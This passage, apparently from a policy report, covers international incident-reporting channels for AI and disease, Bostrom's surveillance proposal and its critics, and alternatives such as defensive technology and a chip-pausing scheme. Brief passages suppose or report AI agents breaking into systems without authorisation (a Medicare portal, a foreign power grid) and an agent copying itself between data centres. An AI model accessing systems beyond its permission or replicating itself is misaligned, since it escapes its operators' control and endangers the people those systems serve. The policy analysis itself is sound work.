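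No treaty obliged OpenAI or the US government to tell Australia anything. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A breach that hurt nobody probably would not qualify, and even if it did, California would have no duty to pass the report to Australia. A better rule would require the developer to tell its own government and the affected country within a day or two, through an office staffed around the clock.

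### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to arrange something similar that month, but only for each other. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, keeping the dispute over chip exports out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington a few days later, and their governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The leaders also agreed to improve crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set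 up a new AI safety*).

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, China might think it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A warning from the United States before China found the agent would be some evidence of an accident, though China might not believe it.

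The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger. He says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, US officials might know as little about an American agent in China as the Australian government knew about the one in its Medicare portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

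In November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

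Communication channels between the United States and China have sometimes failed. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline is of little use if one side is too angry to answer, which is most likely during a crisis.

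### A platform for every kind of crisis

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. It would respond to any shock that affected several regions and many parts of life at once, such as a pandemic, a collapse of global trade or a major cyberattack. Guterres wanted authority to bring together governments, UN bodies, development banks and companies as soon as a crisis was large enough, without first negotiating who should attend. The platform would operate for a limited period rather than as a new permanent agency, and it would have no power over states.

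This would help with an emergency that no existing agency was responsible for. After a cyberattack that stopped food shipments, for example, software engineers, shipping companies and aid organisations would need to work together. But some governments feared the platform would give the Secretary-General too much discretion or duplicate the work of other bodies. In September 2024, UN members left the platform out of their Pact for the Future and asked him only to consider how to improve the response to such shocks within his existing authority.

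### Penalties for reporting

Every system described above depends on somebody reporting bad news, which can be expensive. When India reported an outbreak of plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and stopped buying its food. The outbreak killed fewer than 100 people but cost the country an estimated $2 billion. South Africa complained in 2021 that the travel bans imposed over Omicron punished it for detecting the variant quickly. The International Health Regulations require states not to restrict travel and trade more than necessary, and to justify stricter measures to the WHO, but states that ignore these rules face no penalty.

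Suppose a government would lose $1 billion in trade and tourism if it reported an outbreak. If it hides the outbreak, there is a 30 per cent chance that others find out, and it would then lose the same $1 billion plus a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $2.3 billion to make reporting cheaper than hiding. Without a penalty, other countries could achieve the same result by paying the government more than $700 million in compensation for reporting. If better surveillance raised the chance of discovery to 90 per cent, a penalty of just over $110 million would be enough. Monitoring sewage and travellers for new viruses may therefore encourage honest reporting more than any new legal duty would.

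Governments do sometimes meet their reporting duties. South Africa reported Omicron promptly, even though other countries had restricted travel from there over an earlier variant. Scientists can also reveal what governments would prefer to hide. On 11 January 2020 a team in Shanghai published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus without official permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. The published genome let companies begin designing vaccines.

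Banning all travel restrictions would remove much of the penalty for reporting an outbreak, but it would also stop an island from closing its borders to delay the disease by a few weeks. If other countries instead compensated the one that reported, they could still restrict travel to protect themselves. But a government that expects generous compensation might spend less on preventing outbreaks or report ones that don't exist. A fund could limit this by paying only for confirmed outbreaks and covering only part of the loss.

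Companies face a similar choice about whether to report incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led to an Australian investigation and gave the government another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A rule could punish late reports much more heavily than the incidents, so that a company would always do better by reporting immediately.

### The missing powers

The WHO can declare an emergency without the affected state's permission, but no international body can enter a country, contain the harm there or take supplies without consent. Governments are unlikely to give up their general right to refuse. But they could agree to particular steps before an emergency, when nobody knows which country will need help and which will have to give it. The Pandemic Agreement would do this with vaccines. A treaty could do the same with visas and landing rights for a response team, so that a country that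 wanted help didn't have to wait a week for paperwork.

Investigators need governments' consent in advance, because a government with something to hide will refuse them once the emergency has begun. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have already accepted short-notice inspections on paper. A right to visit the site of a suspected outbreak within 48 hours would be useful even if a great power sometimes ignored it, because an open refusal would be a warning to other countries.

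Basic reporting duties exist for disease and nuclear accidents, but no worldwide agreement defines a serious AI incident, requires states to report one or names an office to receive the report. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would begin with common testing methods and reports of incidents across borders. According to Biometric Update, 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed the idea by late November. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but his government has agreed to warn China about incidents. It could offer Australia the same warning without accepting a regulator.

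To contain an AI agent that was copying itself between data centres in several countries, somebody would have to tell each operator which programs to stop, and the operators would need to know that the message was genuine. Governments and cloud companies could agree on contacts, a secure way to send messages, and limited authority to suspend a suspicious program for a few hours. They would also need to rehearse. Services Australia had an address for security warnings and staff who could investigate them, but the news still took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

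## What are the dangers of global enforcement, and what are the alternatives?

International inspectors would miss somebody working alone in a rented garage. To stop that person reliably, a government would need to be able to watch everyone. Nick Bostrom described how it might do so in the paper that set out the vulnerable world hypothesis, and much of the argument about the dangers of global enforcement is a response to him.

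### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scenario is named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of the many ways a government could use such a system.

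Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost, but he says that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor its whole population for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For 8 billion people that would be $1.1 trillion a year, about two-fifths of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. If officers reviewed five minutes of each person's recordings once a year, the work would occupy about 370,000 people full time. Weekly reviews of the same length would occupy 19 million.

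Bostrom argues that governments may have to build this capacity before they know of any technology that requires it. A laboratory might publish a discovery one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments could then have only days or hours to respond, but the system would take years to build. International agreement can be even slower. Everyone knew during the Cold War that nuclear war was possible, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system and leave most of it switched off until an emergency.

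He adds that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to go without such controls, even a well-run democracy whose constitution protects privacy. He compares a democracy that went without them to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom lists the drawbacks only briefly because he considers them well known. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew that everything was being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. Even an inactive surveillance system would carry some of this risk, since a later government could switch it on.

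To reduce the danger, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. But the safeguards in structured transparency work only while the parties stay independent, and a government with this much power could threaten or replace them.

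### False alarms

Even an honest government would accuse far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are so rare. If one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. Suppose a test flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. The world's prisons hold about 11 million people, so locking up everyone the test flagged would increase the prison population by about 70 per cent.

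Bostrom mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The test above would not meet even that standard, because only 0.1 per cent of the people it flagged would be plotters. To meet it, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

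The same test would miss 80 plotters. Civilisation might survive if each could destroy one city, but probably not if each could start a pandemic that killed billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000, the test would need a 99.9987 per cent chance of catching each one.

Testing fewer people changes the result, as the table shows for the same test. The watch list in the last row is hypothetical.

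| Who takes the test | Number of people | Plotters among them | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per plotter found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8,000 | 7,920 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| Specialists who are no more likely than others to be plotters | 200,000 | 0.2 on average | 0.2 on average | 200 | 1,010 |
| People on a watch list that includes half of all plotters | 10 million | 4,000 | 3,960 | 10,000 | 2.5 |

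Testing only specialists leaves just 200 innocent people under suspicion, few enough to investigate each case properly, though it does not improve the ratio. This makes sense while only specialists have the necessary skill. A watch list improves the ratio because investigators already have some reason to suspect the people on it, such as threats they have made. However, it omits half the plotters, including any insider with a clean record, so they are never tested.

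A second test would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 8 million to 8,000, about one for each plotter found. But the mistakes would probably not be independent. If the first test flagged a vaccine researcher because of her purchases, the second probably would too.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A short call from a freedom officer is a nuisance, while prison can ruin a life. Bostrom also mentions milder policies, such as denying suspects access to dangerous equipment or making only people of "heightened concern" wear the tags.

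### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any similar harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg calculated that a nuclear bomb and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams.

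Kelly's claim is probably too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed the 149 other people on board, and few individuals in the ancient world could have killed that many people except by arson. Lethality per dollar is also a poor measure of weapons that copy themselves, because the attacker pays only for the first copy. Bostrom's best reply to Hanson is that past trends can't settle the question, because his own hypothesis is about technologies that nobody has invented yet. This is fair, but it also means he can't cite a trend as evidence that such a technology is coming.

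Another of Hanson's objections is harder to answer. He worries that unlikely disasters make bad policy, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. Some imaginable extreme scenarios favour more government and others favour less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He would rather improve institutions in general, so that people could get the benefits of government with fewer of its drawbacks. Bostrom agrees that somebody has to weigh both kinds of disaster, but he does not attempt it in his paper.

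### Lasting totalitarianism

Bryan Caplan, another economist, did try to estimate the risk of lasting totalitarianism. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none of the main ones lasted very long. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan asks whether such governments are inherently short-lived or whether we were just lucky. If it was luck, he thinks totalitarianism is among the most important catastrophic risks to prevent.

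Caplan argues in his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended mostly by luck. Stalin and Mao were secure even while their policies starved millions of people, and their regimes softened only after they died and less committed leaders took over. Caplan thinks officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, as communist Albania did, but it would fall behind them and might become easy to overthrow. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate safely.

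Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one remains. He admits that these figures are guesswork. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically but might not stay that way, and that there would be no free countries left outside it.

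His argument is stronger against world government than against surveillance. He doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarianism last longer, because the police already had dissidents under control and the main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics within the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of power, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats surveillance as a more serious danger. It says that no past regime came close to lasting world domination, but that there is some chance surveillance, AI and autonomous weapons will soon make it achievable.

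Caplan also fears that a narrow international agency could grow into a government. For example, a world environmental agency with enough power to succeed would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. The record of real agencies is reassuring so far. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, still cannot enter a country that refuses to admit it.

He concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people should be slow to believe that humanity is doomed, because many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than the remedies.

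### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023) object in *Existential security* to treating risks as threats. A threat, such as an army at the border, is immediate, and a government can give up its emergency powers when the army leaves. A risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm. Since some risk always remains, emergency measures against it can become permanent and spread into more of life. They consider Bostrom's paper the most dramatic example so far of where this thinking may lead.

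Hobson and Corry also question who would decide what "humanity" needs. States have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and the two warn that the new protectors could be a "global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, urges scholars to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and to make judgements about risk more democratic. Democratic judgement would suit decisions about which research to license, but not cases where open debate would reveal how to do the damage.

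Bostrom can reply that his argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as releasing a plague. But someone would still have to decide which preparations for such an act to forbid, and people disagree much more about those. Bostrom also accepts that, if the only goal is to prevent devastation, one dominant superpower could in theory achieve it by imposing a plan on everyone else in an emergency. This is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear. In June 2026, for example, the American directive against Anthropic's models cut off users in allied countries that had no say in the decision.

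### Liberty and technical progress

Some defenders of political liberty and technical progress think strict control would weaken humanity's best protection. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that problems are inevitable but people can solve them by creating knowledge. On this view, most dangerous technologies have an antidote, and people will find it sooner if research is faster. Suppose a new weapon brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until somebody develops a defence. The total risk is 33 per cent if that takes 20 years, but 18 per cent if faster research cuts the time to ten.

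These writers add that a regulator can't reliably distinguish good inventions from bad ones in advance, so it would delay protective inventions as well as weapons. A ban on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, for example, might stop power companies while a secret weapons programme ignored it. They also point out that governments have committed many of history's worst mass killings against their own people.

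Faster research may also spread the weapon to more people. If this raised the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total risk over ten years would be 34 per cent, slightly more than with slower research. An antidote also has to reach people in time, and the patch against WannaCry did not reach everyone.

Bostrom says that surveillance and world government would protect against a wide range of dangers, not that they would cure everything, as his critics sometimes claim. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum post that criticises his proposal, points this out. It adds that he considers the case for them roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance of being true would therefore have little reason to accept the Panopticon.

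### The case for a world state

Pavel Dufek, a Czech political scientist, thinks it is a mistake to hope for full protection without a world government. His paper *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense* (2019) considers the defence of the Earth against asteroids. Many supporters of such a defence want "global governance without government", in which states, courts and agencies cooperate but no single body has final authority. Dufek objects that this arrangement produces overlapping and conflicting rules, and that asteroid defence would be one concern among many, with no right to take priority in an emergency. He argues that the rule of law requires the law to be the same for everyone and impossible to escape, which in turn requires an authority with the power to enforce it.

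Dufek concludes that people can't have both planetary defence and the local self-government that its supporters promise. He argues that people who want this protection should admit what it requires, but he takes no position on whether a world state would be desirable.

One capable country could deflect an asteroid, so asteroids are not the best example of a threat that requires global enforcement. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. The case for global enforcement is stronger when individuals or small groups have weapons that replicate. If one badly policed country can endanger everyone, every country has to control its own population, including countries that would rather not. But a state can refuse to join a treaty, or leave one, as North Korea did. Only a body that no state could leave or disobey could guarantee compliance, and that body would be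 a government even if its members called it something else.

Even a world state could not guarantee that nobody would break its laws. Japan's government had full authority over Aum Shinrikyo's members and still failed to stop them. States have also achieved universal cooperation without a world government, both to eradicate smallpox and to phase out nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals. Dufek is probably right that voluntary cooperation cannot provide complete protection, but it can still make a catastrophe much less likely.

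### Alternatives to watching everyone

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials, in the fields that look most dangerous. The table compares four broader approaches by how well they would work against each motive for defection.

| Approach | Malice | Private gain | Mistaken good intentions | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm, unless the attacker finds a way around it | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
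| Voluntary restraint | Gives attackers less research to copy | Works if funders and journals refuse support | Works if people listen to their peers | Works only if the dangerous work stops |
| Agreements among a few capable states | Helps mainly by keeping materials out of reach | Works on companies in those states | Works if each state consults the others before allowing risky projects | Works if they inspect their own laboratories and companies |
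| Control of scarce inputs | Works until the attacker finds a substitute | Works if suppliers can refuse a sale | Works if suppliers can refuse a sale | Does little about accidents by approved users |

### Defensive technology

Bostrom supports what he calls "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, it helps to have a vaccine before someone makes the biological weapon it protects against.

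In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out such a plan for pandemics. He warned that thousands of people may become able to start a pandemic. He proposed slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge and sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as sewage, which could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. He also proposed better protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water and power, and lamps that kill airborne germs with far-ultraviolet light.

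Such defences do not have to be perfect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person passed the virus to about 2.57 others. If better masks prevented 40 per cent of infections and cleaner air prevented 40 per cent of the rest, that number would fall to 0.93 and the outbreak would die out. Masks and cleaner air would together have to prevent more than 93 per cent of infections to stop a virus as contagious as measles, which spreads from each case to about 15 people when nobody is immune.

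Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, extended the idea to other fields in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. He wants people to invest in secure software, vaccines, clean air and other technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. People who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority to decide who is dangerous. Buterin gives the example of Switzerland, a free society that benefited from mountains that made it hard to invade.

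But defensive technology can protect people only if it exists and someone pays for it. Nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear explosion. A restaurant that installs germ-killing lamps pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its customers would otherwise have infected. Governments would therefore probably have to subsidise or require such protection.

### Mirror bacteria

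Scientists sometimes give up dangerous work even when no law requires it. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always build their proteins and DNA from only one. Some biologists hoped to make a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They asked researchers not to make such bacteria, and funders not to pay for them, without strong evidence that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

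The case is encouraging because people who stood to gain from the research helped warn of its dangers. But restraint was also fairly easy, because the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, and researchers still disagree about how much of the work towards a mirror cell should stop.

Ćirković wants scientists to look for such dangers systematically. He proposes a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech tree" in a strategy game, showing which inventions depend on which others. Researchers could then identify the dangerous ones and avoid them. He compares the map to a good car mechanic's mental picture of an engine, which doesn't have to include every detail to be useful. He accepts that it could be extremely difficult to predict complex social effects. A detailed public map would also show terrorists which technologies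 are dangerous.

Voluntary restraint can fail if one person ignores it. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before resolving questions of safety and public consent. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Mirror bacteria are harder to make, so a lone defector would need many discoveries that other scientists had not yet made. Restraint by legitimate scientists could therefore keep mirror bacteria out of terrorists' reach, even though terrorists would not restrain themselves.

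### Agreements among a few capable states

When only a few states have a dangerous capability, they can control it without waiting for the rest of the world. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began working out common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Each government enforces the group's rules, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws.

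A small group of states has fewer members that could fail to prevent a disaster. If each state had a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing one in a given year, the chance that at least one state failed would be 0.3 per cent with three states and 18 per cent with 195. A small group can also agree to halt a risky project that any one member would hesitate to give up alone.

Members of a group that controls exports of a technology can make exceptions for their friends. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from one of its main rules, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside such a group may also see it as a cartel and develop the technology themselves. The group's control weakens as more countries succeed, so for AI it might last only a few years.

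### Control of scarce inputs

Besides screening orders for synthetic DNA, governments could restrict who may make it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so customers would not need their own machines.

In 2025, Buterin published a plan for pausing most of the world's AI computing for a year or two if AI became too dangerous, without monitoring what everyone does with their chips. Large AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. The plan would not affect chips sold without this control built in, and any one of the three bodies could shut down all the chips that have it by refusing to sign.
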